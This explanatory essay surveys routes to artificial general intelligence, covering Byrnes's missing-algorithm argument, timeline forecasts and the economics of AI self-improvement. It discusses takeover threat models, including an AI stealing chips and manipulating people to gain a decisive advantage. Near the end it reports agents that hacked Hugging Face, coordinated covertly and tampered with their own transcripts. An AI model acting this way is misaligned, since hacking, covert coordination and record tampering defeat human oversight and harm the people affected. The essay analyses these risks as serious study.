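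Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, also wants systems that predict and plan. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his company, AMI Labs. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions, so the system can compare plans before acting. Park (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that robots will need a completely new kind of AI to do things nobody trained them to do.

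François Chollet focuses more on what a better algorithm would achieve than on how it would work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to master chess isn't very intelligent, however well it plays. In his ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

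The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbols, meaning explicit rules that apply to any input. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he describes a 1990s experiment in which he trained a network to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. The network could copy most new numbers with that ending, but it failed when the last digit changed. A person would see that the rule is to repeat the input. Marcus therefore favours hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, and he counts the loops, conditional rules and Python interpreters in today's scaffolds as symbolic AI. If he is right about that, developers have already added some of what he thought was missing, and his position is closer to the scaffolding route than to Byrnes's.

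These proposals would discard different amounts of current AI. The blogger Scott Alexander compares AI methods to a family tree and asks how closely AGI will be related to language models. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he reasons that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He writes that LeCun departs from current methods at the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and that Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. If AGI is a close relative of language models, more of the existing data centres, engineering skill and safety research will be useful for it. The claim that AGI needs a new paradigm is therefore too vague to support much of a forecast.

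### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's argument begins with the claim that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, which together learn vision, language, movement and reasoning. If Byrnes is right, one algorithm can acquire very different abilities.

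He then argues that the algorithm can't be very complicated, because its description has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. Byrnes adds that relatively little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, which leaves little room for new machinery.

The next premise is that humans learned every trade with one brain design. Evolution never selected people for their ability to build computers or rockets, yet they built both with brains that evolved on the African savannah. A person can learn industrial design, or how to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, without a new kind of brain. Byrnes thinks a single AGI design could learn new jobs in the same way. He expects the work of adapting AI to each new job to disappear, while many people expect AI systems to take it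 over.

Nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of theories, and the simulations built on them are toy models. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program with the cortex's abilities. Byrnes concludes that a very different learning algorithm exists, that it can reach general intelligence, and that people are already looking for it.

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible in a small object that runs on about 20 watts and learns from one lifetime of experience, but this doesn't rule out language models getting there in another way. Byrnes believes that they can't, even with reinforcement learning and better scaffolds, but says he won't argue for that in the essay. The genome premise is also weaker than it looks, because 750 megabytes leaves room for an algorithm much more complicated than the one that trains a language model. The AI safety researcher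 Ryan Greenblatt made a related point in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that much of the core of a modern language model could be explained in about 30 pages, even though language models took many years to develop, and that the brain looks far more complicated.

#### Scale and culture

Another explanation for human abilities is that the human brain, which has the same main parts as other primates' brains, grew large enough for language, and people could then build on what earlier generations had learned. People with modern-sized brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. This is easier to explain if farming and science depended on accumulated knowledge as well as on the brain's learning algorithm, although climate and population may also have delayed farming.

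If scale and culture account for most of the difference between humans and other animals, AI may not lack any special algorithm. Language models train on humanity's written record, so they already have much of the benefit of culture. In that case, the leap humans made with language would be no reason to expect a similar sudden leap from AI.

To argue that the brain does more than absorb culture, Byrnes cites deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language with its own grammar, without a grammatical language to copy. He expects that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not develop a grammar. The Nicaraguan case is good evidence that brains can create structure absent from their experience. But the language developed in a community, as younger children extended what older ones had begun, so culture also contributed.

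The cultural explanation weakens Byrnes's case that an algorithm is missing. It is weaker evidence that such an algorithm would be harmless, because an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could acquire human culture by reading the whole internet.

### How small numbers lead to large risks

The existence of a better algorithm doesn't by itself imply a sudden catastrophe, so Byrnes also relies on three estimates in *Foom & Doom 1*, about training compute, further research and calendar time.

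#### Training on about one gaming chip

Byrnes estimates that a single gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AGI and to run it at human speed. He also says that training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. His comparison is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10^22. One H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten running at full speed would finish training in about 23 days. This roughly fits his expectation that researchers would use ten or so and train for a couple of weeks. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $17,000.

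Byrnes bases his estimate of tens of thousands of possible builders, and his pessimism about regulation, on this low compute requirement. The requirement also affects what AGI could do once it exists. One objection to extinction scenarios is that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and chip factories. Byrnes expects that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, and he thinks these AGIs could keep themselves going after very little preparation.

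He bases the compute estimate largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, the cost would return to GPT-4's level, which many companies could afford by now but a hobbyist couldn't.

#### Up to 30 person-years of further work

Byrnes estimates that once the new method does anything impressive and relevant to AGI, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

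Byrnes explains the difference by how the two kinds of system acquire knowledge. A language model learns much of what people know by imitating text, so it becomes useful early, but he believes imitation limits how capable it can become. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. It would seem irrelevant and attract little money or attention until it could do something that language models can't, and by that point its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player but little more to become far better than any human.

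The result would be a superintelligence that nobody had deployed in a weaker form. A developer with low costs doesn't need early revenue, and its engineers could work on obvious improvements instead of a product. Society would then have no experience of how customers use the technology, what accidents it causes or how criminals misuse it. Laboratory tests might not help much either, because a system that keeps learning could fail a task during testing and learn to do it later. Chollet's definition of intelligence implies the same difficulty, since a test of a system's current skills can miss how quickly it learns new ones.

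#### Two years or less

Byrnes estimates that it would take 0 to 2 years for the new method to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. At the low end, one training run might pass both points in the same week. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could choose to go more slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best. Researchers who waited for the method to look important before studying its safety would have almost no time to do so.

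A rapid rise could also give one system a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to crush or co-opt all its competitors. Byrnes uses the term "free energy" for unexploited opportunities to gain power, such as poorly secured chips or people who are easy to manipulate. If AI improved slowly, weaker systems would have time to use up these opportunities or help people remove them, but a rise of two years or less would leave most of them for the first superintelligence. He argues that a few intermediate generations wouldn't change the outcome, because at least one would still be enough of an improvement on the last to overpower everything before it. The danger depends on the AI's goals, and Byrnes expects it to be ruthless by default.

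If training is so cheap that thousands of groups can do it, several may succeed at about the same time, especially if they work from the same published research. One system would then get a decisive advantage only if it pulled ahead faster than the others caught up. Byrnes thinks it would, because the first AI to steal chips could use them to steal more. But this assumes that an AI can quickly turn computing power into control over the world, which doesn't follow from training being cheap.

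### The premise that divides Byrnes from LeCun

Byrnes and LeCun agree that language models won't lead to human-like intelligence and that something quite different will have to replace them, but they disagree about the risk. In February 2026, when Liron pressed him for a number, Byrnes put the probability of catastrophe at 90%. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

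LeCun's reassurance also depends on the premise that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas. Park reported that LeCun argued in Seoul that, for this reason, an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that once someone has the main idea, there will be very little left to do.

Suppose someone discovers the missing algorithm in 2035. If it needs ten more years of engineering and ever larger data centres, the public will see weak versions, companies will sell them, and governments will have time to react. If it needs a few chips and 30 person-years of work, a team of 15 could have a superintelligence by 2037. The two cases differ only in how much compute and work are needed after the discovery.

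LeCun is also confident because he considers recent incidents "totally preventable". He blames them, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, on leaky sandboxes and poor oversight. He has also said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But engineers made jets safe through decades of testing and accident investigation. If the new kind of AI arrives as Byrnes expects, they won't have decades to make it safe, so LeCun's argument also relies partly on gradual progress.

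Other sceptics assume instead that the discovery is a long way off. If they are right, the danger would come later but no less suddenly. Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm is "probably" 5 to 25 years away. He thinks even 25 years would justify urgent preparation, since people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement or climate change.

### How long the discovery might take

Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily remote even if it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he expects a breakthrough of similar size in about nine more years.

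The rule can be derived by assuming that the present is a random moment in the interval between two breakthroughs. The fraction of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a years have passed since the last breakthrough. The wait will last more than t further years only if the fraction already passed is less than a/(a + t), so the chance of still waiting is

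P(still waiting after t more years) = a/(a + t)

With a = 9, the median wait is nine years, and there is a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough within three years. For a breakthrough as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a is 16, so the median wait is 16 years, with a one-in-four chance within about five.

With a = 9, the formula also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, and the average wait is infinite. The chance of a breakthrough is 36% within five years, 38% between five and 25 years, and 26% after that. This forecast is much less certain than Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25 years".

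One problem is the choice of prior, meaning what we assume about breakthroughs before looking at the current wait. Lindy's Law treats the length of that wait as almost the only evidence. We could instead assume that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate and estimate that rate from history. The time since the last breakthrough would then make no difference, but the results would depend on which breakthroughs we count. Alexander's list of landmarks contains multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024.

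| Assumption | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's Law, counting from the transformer | 3 years | 9 years |
| Lindy's Law, counting from deep learning | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Constant rate, two breakthroughs in the 59 years since 1967 | 8.5 years | 20 years |
| Constant rate, three breakthroughs in the 16 years since 2010 | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |

The last two rows use the same list but differ by a factor of more than five. The third row includes only deep learning and the transformer, while the fourth also includes smaller advances.

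The reference class is a bigger problem. Alexander's list contains steps that turned out to lead to language models, and the missing algorithm may not be that kind of discovery. If it requires understanding how the cortex learns, which researchers have tried and failed to work out for about 70 years, Lindy's Law would give a median wait of another 70 years and a one-in-four chance of success within about 23. A new paradigm as important as the transformer also wouldn't necessarily produce AGI. If each one had a one-in-three chance of being sufficient, the 25% chance within three years would fall to about 8%.

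Alexander considers his estimates an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI may soon do some of the research. This is a reasonable argument for a shorter wait, but more researchers won't help much if they all work on language models. He himself says the leading companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while scaling still works.

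His calculation shows that even if language models aren't enough for AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is too far away to worry about. This kind of evidence can't rule out a discovery in the next few years, but the numbers are too sensitive to the assumptions to support a particular date.

Alexander and Byrnes also expect different things to happen after the discovery. Alexander thinks that if scaling stalled, companies would try the ideas they already had, run the best one on their existing compute, and continue at about the same rate as before. This is why he thinks we can forecast by extrapolating from language models even if they never become AGI. If Byrnes is right that the new method would need a thousandth as much compute, we can infer very little about it from the old trend.

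### Objections to a sudden arrival

#### Someone would have found it already

AI companies have enormous incentives to find a better algorithm, so perhaps there isn't one. Byrnes admits that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they first become possible. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can miss good ideas, but the search for a better suitcase did not have the billions of dollars that AI research has.

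A closer comparison is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Researchers were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes's other comparison was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He thought an elegant proof might exist but be hard to find.

The objection is a good reason to expect the search to be difficult, but it can't show that there is nothing to find, since the brain learns somehow. The objection would be stronger with evidence that the cortex uses much the same methods as current neural networks, because the companies might then already have the main idea.

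#### Weak versions come first

Greenblatt's objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* applies even if language models can't become superintelligent. He expects the first working version of any new paradigm to be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, which would make the transition even smoother.

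At the rate language models have improved, removing a thousandfold inefficiency would take between five and seven years, compared with Byrnes's maximum of two. This range comes from three estimates he cites in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance: a halving every eight months, a threefold improvement each year, and a fourfold improvement each year. He replies that the long series of improvements to language models comes largely from their reliance on data and compute, and that a brain-like algorithm wouldn't need such a series. He also expects 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to supply the details once someone understands the broad outline.

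Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that each tenfold increase in its compute improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human players' skill. Going from a skilled human to far beyond the best human would then take 30 to 300 times more compute. In practice, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI matches top humans. He puts the full improvement at 5.5 standard deviations, which would take almost 40,000 times more compute at that rate. Even if a skilled-human AGI took as little compute to train as Byrnes thinks, its strongly superhuman successor would take nearly 40 times GPT-4's compute.

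Byrnes could respond that the successor doesn't need that much more training. Developers could run the original faster, make many copies, and let the copies share what they learn. Greenblatt agrees there is plenty of room for this sort of improvement. A million fast copies of a good scientist might be dangerous enough, though they would need far more hardware than a single gaming GPU.

Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that each helped a little, because natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful (or at least harmless) at the time. Engineers who rediscovered these innovations one at a time should therefore get gradually better systems. A reply compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed that engine in small steps from cruder machines, but someone who copied it piece by piece might have nothing that worked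 until the last piece was in place. Byrnes answers that partial versions may work but won't impress anyone as long as language models do the same things better.

That answer makes a late surprise more plausible, but it doesn't justify a limit of 30 person-years. A method could lag behind language models for a decade, overtake them, and still need years of work and large data centres to become superintelligent. Greenblatt expects a takeoff of roughly six months to a few years, and thinks a decade is possible. So a person can accept that general intelligence will come from a missing algorithm and still reject most of Byrnes's scenario.

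#### Language models may find it themselves

If AI systems can do original research, one of them might discover the new algorithm. Byrnes doubted this in 2025, when he expected language models to remain useful research tools, like search engines or programming software, rather than become independent researchers. In February 2026 he told Liron that he supposed he was surprised by how much they could do. He also withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", since chess engines keep getting better at chess without becoming general. But he still thought language models struggled more the less a problem resembled anything in their training data.

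He had chosen the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how elusive an insight can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then found a proof while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted it. A formal proof is much longer than the ideas behind it, so we can't tell from the length whether it contains an elegant argument. But the result makes it hard to treat language models as just better search engines.

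AI agents searching for a learning algorithm would have no equivalent of the proof checker they can use when proving theorems. The obvious way to test a candidate is to train a system with it and see what the system learns. Byrnes estimates that such tests would take little compute, so agents could run thousands of them. But he also thinks that almost-finished versions of the algorithm will look unimpressive. If so, most of the tests would give the agents little sign that they were close.

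Byrnes's second answer is that he isn't sure it matters who discovers the algorithm. It would be just as cheap and powerful if a language model found it, and he is mainly concerned with what happens afterward. This is a fair defence of his claim that the algorithm would be dangerous, but it is harder to reconcile with his expectation that superintelligence will appear in a world much like today's. If language models can invent a new paradigm, governments and companies will already have seen AI do original research, and they will have many copies of those models to help them prepare.

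## General intelligence from AI that improves AI

An AI that could discover a new learning algorithm could also find many smaller improvements to its successors, and each successor might be better at finding the next ones. The argument that this feedback could take AI far beyond human ability is 60 years old. Economists have recently expressed it in equations, which make it easier to see what must be true for progress to keep speeding up.

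### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

"Unquestionably" is too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that improvements may get harder to find, or that the process may run short of something other than intelligence. If a machine is twice as good at design as its predecessor but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, that improvement will take longer than the last one.

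In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky reframed the argument as a question of how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that further gains in intelligence don't always become drastically harder. This evidence is indirect, since natural selection works very differently from a research team.

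Nick Bostrom condensed the question into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, human developers supply the effort. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system itself contributes most of it. If the effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be faster than exponential.

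The formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides equal. The claims that could be wrong are about how the two quantities change, and they depend on how we measure intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The rating is a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential on that scale.

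### One program or a whole laboratory

People use "recursive self-improvement" for two different processes. In one, a program rewrites its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Genewein and colleagues note that the machine would need complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove.

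In the other kind of self-improvement, AI systems do the work of an AI laboratory by writing code, running experiments and training the next model, which is a separate system with its own weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for the end of this process, when an AI can design and develop its successor without human help. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. People can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether self-improvement has begun.

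A program rewriting itself might become far more capable overnight on a single computer, whereas a laboratory improving AI needs chips, electricity and time, and its staff have a chance to notice what is happening. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that training runs can take three months or more. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold much faster, but Ord doubts that this would lead very far if the model inside stayed the same. Most recent arguments are about the laboratory, as is the rest of this section.

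### A route or a multiplier

The first AI system able to do AI research has to come from scaling, a new algorithm or better scaffolding, because self-improvement can't begin until one exists. AI systems doing research would then make progress in much the same ways. Genewein and colleagues list three: better code and designs, data that later systems can reuse, and a better division of labour among agents. On this view, self-improvement multiplies the speed of progress along the other routes.

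AI that improves AI is a separate route to general intelligence if the system that starts the process isn't yet generally intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at most other things could help build AGI. But Cunningham and colleagues also say this could fail if AI became superhuman at making algorithms more efficient while a shortage of data held back its other abilities.

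In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercially available AI to train the largest language model it could. From that one request, the AI trained a small model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The test shows that AI can carry out the steps of training a model, but not that it can build something better than itself, since the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

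### When progress speeds up

The usual model avoids the problem of measuring intelligence by tracking efficiency instead. Let S be the software level, meaning how much research a chip can do when it runs the current AI. S grows at the proportional rate

(dS/dt)/S = k·R^λ·S^(−β)

where R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, R^λ is the optimisation power, and S^β/k is the recalcitrance to a given percentage improvement.

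Research effort combines labour L with R&D compute C, the computing power available for experiments:

R = L^a·C^(1−a)

With a = 0.55, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46%.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much work, so L = hS for some constant h. If C is also fixed, then

(dS/dt)/S = k·h^(aλ)·C^((1−a)λ)·S^(aλ−β)

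Everything before the last term is constant, so the growth rate rises over time only if aλ is greater than β. This means each improvement has to add more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the same condition in different notation.

#### Two worked cases

With illustrative values of a = 0.55 and λ = 1, progress accelerates if β = 0.5 and fades if β = 0.7.

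Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their calculation, which is the same as setting a = 1. They use the average of estimates from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. The table uses that starting pace for every case, including one that combines their estimates with a = 0.55.

| Case | aλ − β | Change in time per doubling of S | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
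|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | +0.05 | 3% shorter each time | 1.4 times the starting rate | 39 months |
| β = 0.7 | −0.15 | 11% longer each time | 0.35 times | 75 months |
| Chan and colleagues, no compute limit | +0.39 | 24% shorter each time | 15 times | 18 months |
| The same estimates with a = 0.55 | −0.24 | 18% longer each time | 0.19 times | 106 months |

Ten doublings would take 45 months at a constant pace, so progress with β = 0.5 is only slightly faster than it would be without acceleration. For the growth rate to rise tenfold in that case, software would have to improve by a factor of 10^20, and it would probably reach some limit long before that. A dramatic explosion requires aλ to exceed β by a wide margin. Chan and colleagues' estimates provide that margin, but it disappears if experiments matter nearly as much as labour.

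The condition also does not specify how sharply progress would speed up when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI agent generates about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for uncertainty. By comparison, leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

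If labour grew a thousandfold, research effort would grow about 45-fold in this model. With β = 0.7, progress would start to slow immediately, but software would have to improve by a factor of about 10^11 before growth fell back to its old rate. Progress that slows from the start could therefore still transform the world. But the first doubling would take three days, which is hard to believe when a single training run can take three months. The formula for research effort probably overstates how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

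#### When labour can't replace compute

Suppose every researcher needs a fixed number of chips for experiments. Once all the chips are in use, more researchers add nothing, so R stays constant and growth slows whenever β is above zero.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The formula R = L^a·C^(1−a) assumes σ = 1. With σ = 0.5 it becomes

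R = 1 / (a/L + (1−a)/C)

If L and C both start at 1 and a = 0.55, multiplying labour by 1,000 multiplies research effort by 2.2, compared with 45 before. Even unlimited labour would hardly increase it further.

Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β.
- If σ is exactly 1, aλ must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as AI improves.

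A negative β is implausible, because then a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Counting compute in the ordinary way gave 2.58, which would mean that each can easily replace the other. Counting how many nearly full-sized experiments a company could run gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace compute at all. The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the experiments grew so much that each became more expensive. The data can't settle which result is right, because there were only 27 observations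 and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

The main reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments, as they do when they use scaling laws to predict the loss of larger models. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the condition for an explosion, even if it cuts the compute needed for research by a factor of a thousand. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the largest models grew. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem on their own either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final training run equally.

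Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which companies spend on more chips. An intelligence explosion driven by this loop would need years of manufacturing and construction, giving outsiders more time to see it coming.

### Objections to the other premises

The model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that many observers think autonomous AI currently finds only the easy improvements. Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, the part of the work that doesn't speed up limits the whole process. If people must still do 5% of the work at the old speed, the process can never run more than 20 times faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. But it argues that most progress comes from steady experimentation,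 which AI is good at, and that judgement about what to try next may be just another skill that AI learns.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models an explosion in which people always keep some share of the tasks. The share that AI can do has to grow fast enough, and so does the amount of work AI gets out of each chip. Without the first, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. Without the second, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return on research effort for each, and both must exceed 1:

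| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Growth in work done per chip | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the true chance is probably lower if the other estimates are right.

AI might also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one free, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining step. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is now about three-fifths as strong as it must be to sustain itself, and that it is getting stronger.

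Another objection is that nobody knows β or λ well. Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains they count as software progress may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out later stages of training and better scaffolds, which could make them too low. An average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, while economists usually assume that researchers get in one another's way.

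Ord objects that equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, when each trip around the loop takes time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if that time shrinks quickly towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. He considers it more plausible that the loop gets shorter as AI takes over from people, growth then settles at a fast exponential rate, and capability finally levels off at some ceiling. The ceiling could come from the hardware, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data.

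This rules out the most extreme mathematical result but not the danger. The argument for catastrophic risk requires only a large and rapid increase in capability, and the ceiling could be far above human level. Ord also points out that S measures how much work AI can do rather than how intelligent it is. If the AI can use its research to make itself smarter, the model may underestimate the effects. If a million ordinary researchers can't replace one brilliant one, the model may overestimate how quickly the process would start.

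### How the feedback creates risk

#### Progress outruns oversight

If AI progress became ten times faster, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. AI would then advance by more than that during a six-week safety review of one model. Developers would have to either release or use new systems before the review ended, or slow down to wait for it.

Some defences would speed up as well. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help both attackers and defenders in computer security. Biology could favour attackers more, because even if AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. As AI takes over more of the research, people could also lose the expertise they need to check it.

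The usual reply is that AI will do safety research too. Conitzer favors some help from AI but finds fully automating alignment research almost contradictory. The AI that takes over the work would be the last one humans align, and they would have to get it right without that AI's help. A lack of good tests might stall self-improvement before it became dangerous. But if capability is easier to measure than safety, the process could continue without anyone knowing whether it was safe.

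#### A small lead becomes decisive

With software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a company six months behind the leader has software about 2.5 times less efficient. If both companies improved their software ten times faster, the same six months would amount to about 13 doublings, or a 10,000-fold gap. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or take action first.

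The argument that a small lead could produce a single winner assumes that the leader can keep its discoveries secret and quickly turn better software into real power. But rivals could steal or rediscover the ideas, and building factories and running laboratory experiments would still take time. If improvements slow down instead of accelerating, a company six months behind will gradually catch up in relative terms. AI that improves AI strengthens the case for worrying about a single winner, but a small lead becomes decisive only if growth stays fast for long enough.

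#### The best systems stay inside the company

A company that can turn computing power directly into better AI has less reason to sell access to its best model. Chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time, and competitors can study a model once it is released. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or don't specify what companies must disclose. Governments might therefore learn about an intelligence explosion only from its results.

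A company's incentive to keep its models secret is strongest if software improvements alone can drive an intelligence explosion. If compute is the bottleneck, the company has to buy more chips, and selling its models is one way to pay for them. A compute bottleneck would therefore slow progress and make secrecy less attractive.

#### A misaligned system shapes its successor

An AI that designs training data, writes the tests and chooses which changes to keep can influence the next model in many ways, and could accidentally pass on its flaws. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Ord considers the possibility that one misaligned AI deliberately corrupts every system that comes after it.

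When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they showed some of the behaviour an AI would need to influence its successor. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. They weren't trying to influence a successor, but this kind of coordination and concealment would make such an attempt hard to detect.

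A misaligned AI would face its own alignment problem, since it couldn't be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. It might therefore prefer not to build one. This is a reason to doubt that it would deliberately corrupt a successor, but it could still do so by accident.

### Conitzer's doubts about safety

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with AI self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in computer networks, to understanding how to align much more advanced AI, to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the group disagreed so widely because its members were imagining different outcomes.

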